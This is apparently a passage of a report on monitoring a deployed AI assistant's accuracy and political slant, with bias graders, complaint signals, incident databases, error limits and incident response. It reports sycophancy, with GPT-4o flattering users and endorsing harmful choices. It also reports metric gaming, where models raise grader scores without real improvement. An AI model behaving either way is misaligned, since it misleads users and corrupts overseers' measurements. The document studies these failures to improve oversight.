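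Even a very low rate of slant can mean many slanted answers. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 0.01% of that is an upper limit of 260,000 a day, or about 95 million a year. How much these answers matter depends on whether they mostly lean the same way, which the estimate doesn't measure.

False alarms can't have inflated the estimate much, because the grader flagged so few answers. Missed cases are a bigger concern. If the grader caught only a fifth of the slanted answers, the true rate would be five times the measured one. OpenAI checked the grader against its reference answers but doesn't report the grader's sensitivity on live traffic, the sample size, or the score at which an answer counted as biased. That cut-off could change the estimate a lot, because even the reference answers scored above zero.

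The grader was an OpenAI model applying OpenAI's definition of objectivity, so it may fail to flag loaded terms that it would use itself. OpenAI also intended the evaluation to help train its models, and a model trained on a particular grader's scores can raise them without seeming any fairer to readers.

As with factual errors, a grader from another company is only a partial check. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while people in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models may have applied the instructions more consistently, or they may share a slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when the two models disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

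A grader can make errors that don't favour the company that built it. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader with these faults would often label neutral answers as left-leaning and miss nearly all far-right ones. People who validate a slant grader should therefore come from different political parties and not know which model wrote each answer.

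The insurer's main difficulty is finding the relevant answers. If 0.1% of its questions are political, it gets about 200 a month, and a random sample of 1,000 answers would include about one answer to a political question. Its staff should pick out these questions by topic and read all the answers, which would take ten hours. If the insurer prefers its assistant to decline such questions, the staff should check that it declines to argue for a cap on premiums as readily as against one.

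### The US federal purchasing rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, turned it into instructions for federal agencies that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, contains two principles:

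- Truth-seeking: language models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The memo covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to apply it. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They must also require compliance in new contracts, and should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

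An agency may ask for more, including the system prompt, details of any filters, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test, but it doesn't require any particular test or set a passing score.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, and agencies are still implementing it. The Department of Energy did so in May through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory under a Pentagon memo of October 20, which supplies template contract language that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

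The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, has softened the wording of its AI contract clause. Technology companies objected to parts of the draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed points. The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually.

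GSA kept the government's right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. A vendor that doesn't measure bias regularly would struggle to comply, because it would have no baseline for detecting an increase. The law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow, so the wording may change again (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

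### Whether a rule can define neutrality

The case for such rules is that a government serves people of every party. If officials use an assistant to summarise public comments or answer citizens' letters, a hidden slant could affect people who never chose the product. Judging by the user ratings, this concern isn't confined to Republicans. The government is also a customer, and customers routinely set requirements for what they buy. Part of the neutrality principle is fairly modest, since it targets judgements that developers build in deliberately and users can't see. An agency can check for these judgements by reading the vendor's system prompt and training documentation, without deciding where the political centre lies.

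Critics reply that nobody can define neutrality without taking a side. The executive order illustrates the problem. As Harper quotes it, the order forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but the parties disagree on whether DEI is a dogma. OMB left out the reference to DEI when it restated the principle.

OpenAI's wording is more careful, penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist, but somebody still has to decide which views are legitimate. One-sided coverage would slant an answer about a moral dispute, but it is appropriate for a settled factual question, where presenting both sides would mislead. Many political questions involve both facts and values. If a customer asks whether climate change raised her premium, the answer depends partly on evidence and partly on a judgement about what to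 blame. OMB doesn't explain what a vendor should do when a truthful answer seems partisan to half the public.

EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in calling the principles ill-defined and asking GSA to remove them. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the user ratings, objects that the federal effort offers no guidance on how to measure ideological bias or keep the effort from becoming censorship. A vendor that doesn't know what counts as a violation may well train its model to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

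The objection applies more strongly to a general demand for neutrality than to specific tests. If an assistant writes a joke about a Republican senator but refuses to write one about a Democratic senator, an agency can identify the unequal treatment without deciding where the political centre is. Somebody still has to choose the pairs of requests, and people may disagree about whether two requests are true opposites. But if the vendor publishes its prompts, grading instructions and scores, critics can substitute their own pairs and see whether the result changes. Anthropic has published all of these for its test, and M-26-04 allows agencies to ask other vendors for their results and methods.

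## Complaints, corrections and other signals from use

Besides having reviewers mark a monthly sample, the insurer can at little cost record when customers rate answers, complain, correct the assistant or ask to speak to a person. These signals can reveal issues that nobody thought to look for, but only if customers notice the problems and react.

### What each signal tracks

| Signal | What it tracks | When it arrives | Who or what is missing |
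|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | Within seconds | Almost everyone |
| Complaint | A problem serious enough to write about | Days to months later | People who didn't notice or gave up |
| Correction in the chat | A mistake the user recognises | Next message | Users who don't know the right answer |
| Rephrased question | An answer that missed the point | Next message | Users who left, or believed a false answer |
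| Hand-over to staff | Questions the assistant didn't settle | Within minutes | Customers who can't find the option |
| Edit or override by a professional | A difference between the draft and what the professional wanted | Minutes to days later | Errors the professional overlooks |
| Reopened case | A decision that didn't hold | Weeks later | People who accept a wrong decision |
| Refund | A loss the organisation admits | Weeks to months later | People who never ask for one |
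| Incident report by staff | An event that staff recognise as harmful | Days to weeks later | Events that staff consider normal |

Users rarely give ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. For chatbots more generally, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give such ratings.

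A pop-up survey may not help much. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people would probably ignore them, or that only the unhappy would reply. If 10% of the insurer's customers are unhappy, and 8% of those customers answer a survey compared with 1% of everyone else, unhappy customers will send 47% of the replies.

Users' follow-up messages are a more plentiful signal. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the mood of each one as a reaction to the previous answer. About 8% of all turns were positive or negative, mostly negative, and the model's labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases checked. But a third of the conversations contained only one user message, so there was no reaction to classify. At the insurer, a customer who reads that she has 90 days to report storm damage and leaves satisfied would be in this group. Nam and colleagues also warn that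 mood reflects the user's perception, since a correct answer can annoy someone who doesn't understand it.

Developers sometimes use such reactions to train models, with mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* by Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), using the content of users' feedback improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Professionals usually know the right answer, but the share of AI drafts they edit is not an error rate, because some edits add information the model didn't have and others only change the style. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI scribe had drafted the doctor's notes from the conversation. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that doctors edited contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might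 add a test result that nobody had mentioned during the visit, which the draft wasn't wrong to leave out.

Using those edits without filtering them can cause hallucinations. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered, partly synthetic edit data, the models produced more unsupported content. If the insurer's agents edit the assistant's draft letters, staff should separate corrections of facts in the documents from additions and matters of taste before using the edits.

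### Why complaints understate errors

The insurer's assistant gives 7,800 faulty answers a month. If customers notice 20% of them (1,560) and report 5% of those, the insurer receives 78 reports. Treating the reports as the error count would give an error rate of 0.039% instead of 3.9%. The reports may also miss the worst cases. If customers are no more likely to report severe errors than minor ones, the insurer will hear about fewer than one of the month's 78 severe errors on average.

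Some complaints are about correct answers. A customer may complain because the assistant told her, accurately, that her policy excludes floods. If one in every thousand correct answers draws a complaint, that adds about 192 complaints, and only 29% of the total of 270 will concern an actual error.

The number of reports can also double for very different reasons.

| Month | Faulty answers | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
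|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,800 | 20% | 5% | 78 |
| More errors | 15,600 | 20% | 5% | 156 |
| Customers notice more | 7,800 | 40% | 5% | 156 |
| Easier reporting button | 7,800 | 20% | 10% | 156 |
| Fewer errors, but more notice and an easier button | 5,200 | 30% | 10% | 156 |

In the last row, errors fall by a third while reports double. This could easily happen at a conscientious insurer that improves its assistant, shows the policy text beside each answer and adds a reporting button. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping complaints low would have a reason to remove the button.

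Differences in reporting can also hide a gap in service quality. Suppose 3% of English answers and 9% of Spanish answers are faulty, and both groups notice a fifth of the errors. If English speakers report 5% of the errors they notice but Spanish speakers report only 2%, perhaps because the complaint form is in English, the insurer gets 51 English reports and 11 Spanish ones. Those rates, 0.30 and 0.36 reports per thousand answers, make the service look nearly equal.

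Reporting is very uneven in practice. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed written feedback from doctors at a large US hospital system, who commented on 467 of 50,123 visits (0.93%). Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent nothing, while one sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total. Problems specific to sleep medicine were the second-largest group of safety comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. The researchers also note that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it.

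Even people whose job includes recording harm miss much of it. The US health department's inspector general checked whether hospitals had recorded the patient harm that its reviewers had found. According to TechTarget, hospitals missed 49% of these events in October 2018, down from 86% in a 2012 report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often didn't consider the events to be harm, because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. An insurer's customers have no duty to report anything, so they probably report much less.

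The insurer can make a similar check by comparing its 78 confirmed complaints with the 7,800 errors estimated from its random sample, which gives a share of 1%. The estimate from the sample has a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, so the true share of errors that led to confirmed complaints could plausibly be between 0.8% and 1.4%. If the share changes sharply, staff should look for a change in how customers notice or report errors before they conclude anything about the assistant.

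### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Measures of user satisfaction can improve even when a model's behavior gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published a first account on April 29 and a more detailed one on May 2.

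The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how training contributed. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

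The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The company released the new version because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease.

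OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could tell from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the release.

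OpenAI promised several changes to its testing and monitoring:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and take hands-on testers more seriously.
- For some updates, it would let volunteers try the model and comment before release.
- It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.
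- It would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

Neither account gives figures for approval or false statements, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. But the users in the test apparently liked a version that validated people's doubts and that OpenAI later called "overly supportive but disingenuous". User satisfaction can therefore rise even when an assistant becomes less truthful.

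Later evidence from another company's model is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to favourably rate conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might have undermined their judgement. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

The insurer could make OpenAI's mistake on a smaller scale. If it tests new instructions on half of a month's traffic, and customers rate 0.6% of answers, it will get about 600 ratings for each version. That is enough to detect a rise in approval from 80% to 86%. To detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5%, reviewers would have to check about 6,700 answers from each version. The test will therefore often give a clear result on approval but not on errors, and managers may be tempted to decide on approval alone.

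User feedback did help OpenAI discover the problem within days. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe posts complaining that the model had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. They argue that the problem attracted attention because it affected nearly everyone and was easy to show in a funny or alarming post. They contrast it with Reddit threads about users who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation, which drew no comparable public response from OpenAI. They acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix. Customers who are given a wrong storm deadline are even less likely to draw public attention to the error.

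### Court filings and incident databases

Some errors are discovered only after they have left the organisation. Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted court documents citing cases that a language model invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He normally excludes mere allegations, with some exceptions, and doesn't try to cover every fake citation.

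*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and says he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

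The decline may be partly due to cases being found late. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. So Charlotin has probably found more than 200 older cases since December, and he may well find more from recent months.

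The total also depends on which cases a collection counts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026), includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. People without a lawyer account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. Both collections also miss every invented citation that no judge or opponent checked.

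General incident databases rely even more on publicity. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gathered 9,705 articles, all from the news, through three of the best-known databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD. Such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Its collection contains no first-hand accounts from children.

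Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a rising count is hard to interpret. Their argument amounts to

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share recorded

so the count can rise because AI has become more popular or journalists more interested, even if it hasn't become more dangerous. Press interest can also fade. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects individual failures to get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suspects that under-reporting has the larger effect overall.

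Counts of incident reports are also unreliable because one database entry can represent many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two cases, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarised many conversations. They use such figures only as a lower bound on harm, estimate the amount of use separately, and decline to classify a trend when the evidence is too weak.

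### Which signals can serve as outcome metrics

A signal is useful as an outcome metric if the insurer knows how many customers it could have come from and records it whether or not they complain. Hand-overs to staff meet both conditions, since the software logs every one. They measure how often the assistant fails to finish the job, not how often it is wrong, and the insurer can artificially reduce them by hiding the option to reach staff.

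Late claims come closer to measuring harm. Suppose 400 customers asked the assistant about the storm deadline before claiming, and 12 of them (3%) claimed too late, compared with 45 of 3,000 other claimants (1.5%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.2, so even this doubling could be due to chance. The groups may also differ, because people who fear they have missed a deadline are more likely to ask about it. Staff can learn more by reading what the assistant told each of the 12 customers.

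Reopened cases and refunds show what errors cost the insurer. They are useful as a minimum estimate of losses, but they miss customers who accepted a wrong decision, so a fall in refunds doesn't prove that fewer people lost money.

Staff should use ratings, complaints, corrections, rephrased questions, edits and incident reports only to decide where to look, and these signals work well for that. Reading the month's 270 complaints would take 13.5 hours and uncover 78 faulty answers, while 270 random answers would contain about 11. Like other flagged answers, the answers users complained about need weighting before they count towards the monthly error rate.

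The insurer should also look for patterns across complaints, not just settle each one. Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two US reporting systems. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. The vaccine safety system looks for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Its reports helped show that heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was mainly a risk for younger men, and Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by group earlier would have revealed this sooner.

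The insurer's staff could likewise sort complaints each week by topic, language and date. If complaints about sewer backups jump from two a week to nine, the reviewers can grade a random sample of sewer-backup answers from before and after the jump. The comparison may show that the answers have become worse, or only that heavy rain has made more customers ask.

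## Setting limits and responding when they are exceeded

The insurer's staff can't tell from an error rate alone whether to leave the assistant running. They need a limit fixed in advance and a named person who must act when the error rate exceeds it. One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

### Where a limit can come from

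One approach bases the limit on the harm errors do. Suppose a sound answer saves a customer a phone call, worth $4 to her, and a severe error costs her $800 on average. At a severe error rate of 0.5%, one answer in 200 costs a customer $800 and the other 199 save $796 in total, so the assistant does about as much harm as good. A limit based on harm can be stricter for questions about deadlines than for questions about opening hours. But somebody has to guess the costs, and if a severe error really costs $1,600, the break-even rate halves.

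The insurer's limit of 0.5% severe errors is generous. It permits 1,000 severe errors a month, and the customers who lose claims because of them are different from those who are saved a phone call. The insurer is keeping this limit for now because a monthly sample of 1,000 answers is too small to test a much lower one.

The insurer could also compare the assistant with the service it replaced. If its telephone agents gave faulty answers 5% of the time, a 5% limit means that customers are no worse off. This is easy to defend to managers and customers, but published figures for human staff vary too much to borrow:

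- CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, required at least 90% of scores for knowledge on monitored calls to meet expectations, or 93% at newer contractors.
- Outside testers found far worse results. Route Fifty's *Study* (2004) reports that when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) put 300 policy questions to Medicare call centres, only 4% of the answers were correct and complete. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) recalls an earlier finding that the agency's main oversight tools were insufficient to ensure accuracy.
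- In the 2025 tax season, inspectors from TIGTA (2026), the watchdog for the US tax service, made 91 unannounced visits to its help centres. Bramwell, in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, reports that staff failed to give correct tax law guidance in 28 of the 61 visits where they helped the inspectors.

The insurer should therefore have its reviewers mark recordings of its human agents' calls, using the same rubric as for the assistant. The two services would still differ, since an agent can, for example, ask which policy the customer holds before quoting a deadline. A UK minister called the government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, "much more accurate than the human context", but Public Sector Network advises comparing the whole service instead of single answers.

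GOV.UK Chat is also the closest thing to a public precedent for an accuracy level at launch. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy had risen from 76% to 90% when the service decided to open the assistant to everyone with the government's app. Its assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard for published content, and many answers failed because they covered only part of the question. The 10% failure rate therefore includes omissions, unlike the insurer's 3.9%.

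The easiest limit to set is one based on the assistant's own past results. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that, after a quiet release to app users, its assistant performed at the same level over more than 15,000 questions as in the recent pilot. This kind of limit works well for detecting a sudden decline, but an assistant that was poor from the start will pass. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the insurer allows a rise of one point over the previous month, the error rate could climb by 0.2 points every month, or 2.4 points in a year, without exceeding the limit.

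It makes sense to base the limit for severe errors on harm, base the limit for the overall error rate on the service the assistant replaces, and use the baseline to decide when to investigate.

### When the interval includes the limit

Suppose the insurer allows up to 5% of answers to be faulty and estimates that 3.9% are, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4% after correcting for the grader's mistakes. Reviewers also check 1,000 random answers only for severe errors and find two, a rate of 0.2% with an upper bound of about 0.7%. Both estimates are within their limits, but their upper bounds are not, so neither result shows that the assistant meets the limits.

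| Rule | Faulty answers (limit 5%) | Severe errors (limit 0.5%) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the estimate | 3.9%, so keep running | 0.2%, so keep running | Bad assistants pass too often |
| Act on the upper bound | 6.4%, so respond | 0.7%, so respond | Good assistants usually fail |
| Sample more | Undecided | Undecided | Customers keep getting the answers meanwhile |

An insurer that acts on the estimate takes a considerable risk. If the true rates were 6% for faulty answers and 0.8% for severe errors, each estimate would still have about a one-in-five chance of falling within its limit.

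Acting on the upper bound protects customers better because the insurer has to show that the assistant is good enough, but it rarely can with samples this small. If the true rates are 3.9% and 0.2%, the assistant has only about a one-in-seven chance of passing each test. It passes the test for severe errors only if a sample of 1,000 contains none. Managers who see a sound assistant fail most months will probably start to ignore the rule.

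More sampling would help, but for the overall rate the insurer can reuse the 1,000 answers its reviewers have already checked. The reviewers could go back and record every error in them instead of only the severe ones. If the estimate stayed at 3.9%, the interval would be 2.7% to 5.1%, just too wide for the assistant to pass. Using PPI++ to combine these verdicts with the grader's would narrow it to about 3.0% to 4.8%, and the assistant would pass. The staff should choose the method before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick whichever one lets the assistant pass.

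Reviewers need to read more answers to estimate the rate of severe errors. Marking another 1,500 random answers would take 75 hours. If they found three more severe errors, the total would be 5 in 2,500 and the upper bound on the rate would be just under 0.5%. The insurer should also set the size of the extra sample beforehand, since repeated checking can mislead here too.

In the meantime, the insurer can reasonably leave the assistant running while it settles the overall error rate, since most of those errors do little damage. For severe errors, it should act on the upper bound immediately, at least for the topics where they occurred. The baseline supports acting early, because at the normal rate of 78 severe errors a month, or 0.04% of answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or more only about 6% of the time.

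Whatever the error rate, and even if it is uncertain, the insurer has to put each confirmed severe error right for the affected customer, for example by giving her the correct deadline.

### The response, step by step

Suppose both severe errors came after a hailstorm, when the assistant told customers they had 90 days to report damage instead of 60. The insurer's staff would then work through these steps:

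1. Confirm the errors by human review. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first verdicts, checks both answers against the policies in force that day.
2. Find the cause. The score on the nightly questions has dropped, the grader's verdicts on stored answers haven't changed, and the log shows that somebody re-indexed the documents on the 9th. The retrieval software now finds the outdated brochure.
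3. Contain the problem. Staff can roll back to the index of the 8th, stop the assistant from answering questions about deadlines, or route those customers to an agent.
4. Correct the affected users. Staff search the logs since the 9th and find 900 answers about storm deadlines, of which 350 gave 90 days. They write to all 350 customers with the right deadline.
5. Add the failure to the reference set. The question joins the nightly test in several wordings, and the faulty answers join a new version of the set that checks the grader.
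6. Measure again, using the same method as before.

When errors are severe, staff should restrict the topic as soon as they confirm the problem, even if they don't yet know the cause. They can lift the restriction once they have rolled back the index. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, similarly puts containment before eradication and recovery.

Step 4 is easy to neglect because it doesn't reduce next month's error rate. Yet rolling back the index doesn't help the 350 customers who already believe they have 90 days. The insurer should also honour the longer deadline for anyone who relied on it. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, but other organisations didn't necessarily learn from that case. According to MITRE (2024), a New York City official cited it as the kind of incident that would be unacceptable in a government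 service, but the city's own chatbot later contradicted city policy on basic topics.

The repair should also work for questions nobody has tested. The GOV.UK Chat team rules out ad hoc fixes for specific queries because the assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). If the insurer only adds "the storm deadline is 60 days" to the instructions, the assistant may still take a wrong answer about burglary from the brochure.

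The error rate usually falls after an unusually bad month, whatever the staff do, because such a month is partly bad luck. A lower rate next month therefore doesn't prove that the repair worked. Staff can learn more by checking the repaired topic directly, for example by reviewing 300 new answers about storm deadlines.

### Gaps in practice

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report (IR) 8621. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), reports more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence; the workshop's slides use "AI".) The announcement lists areas for future work, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

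According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), investigators struggle to reproduce an incident and find its cause because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. Isolating one computer may not stop an AI agent that has access to many tools and services. The participants recommended common formats for incident reports, better preservation of evidence, and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. If the insurer's assistant can change records in the claims database, for example, staff should rehearse withdrawing that access as well as switching off the chat window.

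Missing evidence would hurt the insurer most. In slides for the workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) says its customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions, and measures of drift. It adds that evidence nobody collected before the incident "does not exist". Without those logs, the insurer could restore the old index but could not find the 350 customers.

*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by ISACA, a professional association, which found that 71% of organisations had run no exercises for AI incidents and only 3% had mature written procedures. The survey covered security incidents such as leaked data and fraud, and organisations may well be even less prepared for wrong answers.

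NIST's guidance may not fill this gap soon. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe one planned workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. A wrong insurance deadline is a malfunction, but it hardly fits that focus.

### Better figures without a better assistant

Once managers have to meet a limit, staff may find ways to improve the figure without helping customers. Participants in the earlier NIST workshops called this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it. The remedy is to publish a second figure that gets worse, or fails to improve, when somebody games the first.

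Tuning the assistant to the grader is probably the easiest mistake to make unintentionally. Suppose staff keep editing the instructions until the grader flags 4.5% of answers instead of 6%. The edits may only have led the assistant to phrase unsupported claims in a way the grader accepts. If the true error rate is still 3.9%, the grader's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to about 42%, and correcting the flagged share with the old sensitivity would give an estimated error rate of about 2%. The flagged share should therefore appear beside the error rate human reviewers find in a fresh random sample. The people who edit the instructions shouldn't see that sample until the reviewers have marked it.

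An assistant can also lower its error rate by refusing more questions, so the error rate is best reported with the abstention rate. GOV.UK Chat's team reports 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate for questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. The team tried to make each change improve at least one of six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and answer rate, without harming the others.

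The overall error rate can stay steady while service gets worse for one group. If the insurer's error rate falls from 3.5% to 3.0% in English and rises from 6.0% to 8.5% in Spanish, the overall rate stays between 3.8% and 3.9%, even though Spanish-speaking customers get over 40% more wrong answers. Reports should show the overall rate with the rate for the worst-served group, and the same limit should apply to both.

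Even accurate figures are useless if nobody has to act on them. Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question, and The Future Society (2026), reporting on an international roundtable, found that response capacity "exists on paper only". Each metric needs one named owner with the authority to restrict the assistant. A useful second figure is the number of exceeded limits with no recorded decision after five working days. The insurer can test its capacity to respond by running an unannounced drill and timing the response.

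### The monthly record

The insurer can fit the month's results on one page. The heading should give the dates, the number of answers, any conversations excluded from the samples, and the versions of the model, instructions, document index and rubric. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for documented results, so the same page can serve as evidence for both.

| Metric | Sample | Grader version | Estimate | 95% interval | Limit | Owner | Decision |
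|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 2,000 graded, 600 marked for calibration | 7 | 3.9% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 5% | Head of customer service | Keep running; mark every error in the random 1,000 |
| Severe errors | 1,000 random, read by people | None | 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.7% | 0.5% | Head of claims | Index restored; write to 350 customers; read 1,500 more answers |
| Faulty answers in Spanish | 500 random, marked by people | None | 6.0% | 4.2% to 8.4% | 5% | Head of Spanish service | Check the Spanish documents; mark 500 more |
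| Questions declined | All answers, sorted by software | None | 4.8% | Full count | 6% | Head of customer service | No action |
| Grader verdicts changed on stored answers | 600 | 7 | 3 | Full count | 10 | Lead analyst | No action |
| Exceeded limits without a decision after five days | All | None | 0 | Full count | 0 | Chief operating officer | No action |

Three of the six results in this example are undecided, which will be common with samples of this size. The insurer should treat a metric that stays undecided for three months as having exceeded its limit. Otherwise, a manager could avoid having to act by keeping the samples small.

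## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

The monthly record is mainly for the insurer's own managers, but an auditor, a business partner or a court may want to compare it with an outside description of good practice, such as NIST's AI RMF. NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use by organisations of any size and sector, so it has no rules specific to chatbots or insurance.

### The four functions

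NIST divides the framework into four functions, and each function into categories and subcategories. Govern applies to everything an organisation does about AI risk, while the other three can apply to a single system. At the insurer, they might work like this:

- Govern: the directors make the head of claims responsible for severe errors and let her restrict the assistant.
- Map: staff write down what the assistant is for, who uses it and what could go wrong, such as a wrong storm deadline or worse answers in Spanish.
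- Measure: reviewers estimate how often these things happen.
- Manage: the head of claims has the old document index restored and writes to the affected customers.

Measure depends on Map because several Measure subcategories cover only what the organisation has "identified in the MAP function". If the insurer's staff never list worse answers in Spanish as a risk, they can complete Measure without comparing answers in the two languages.

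Nine subcategories matter most for monitoring.

| Subcategory | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Choosing metrics for the most significant risks first, and documenting any risks that the organisation won't or can't measure |
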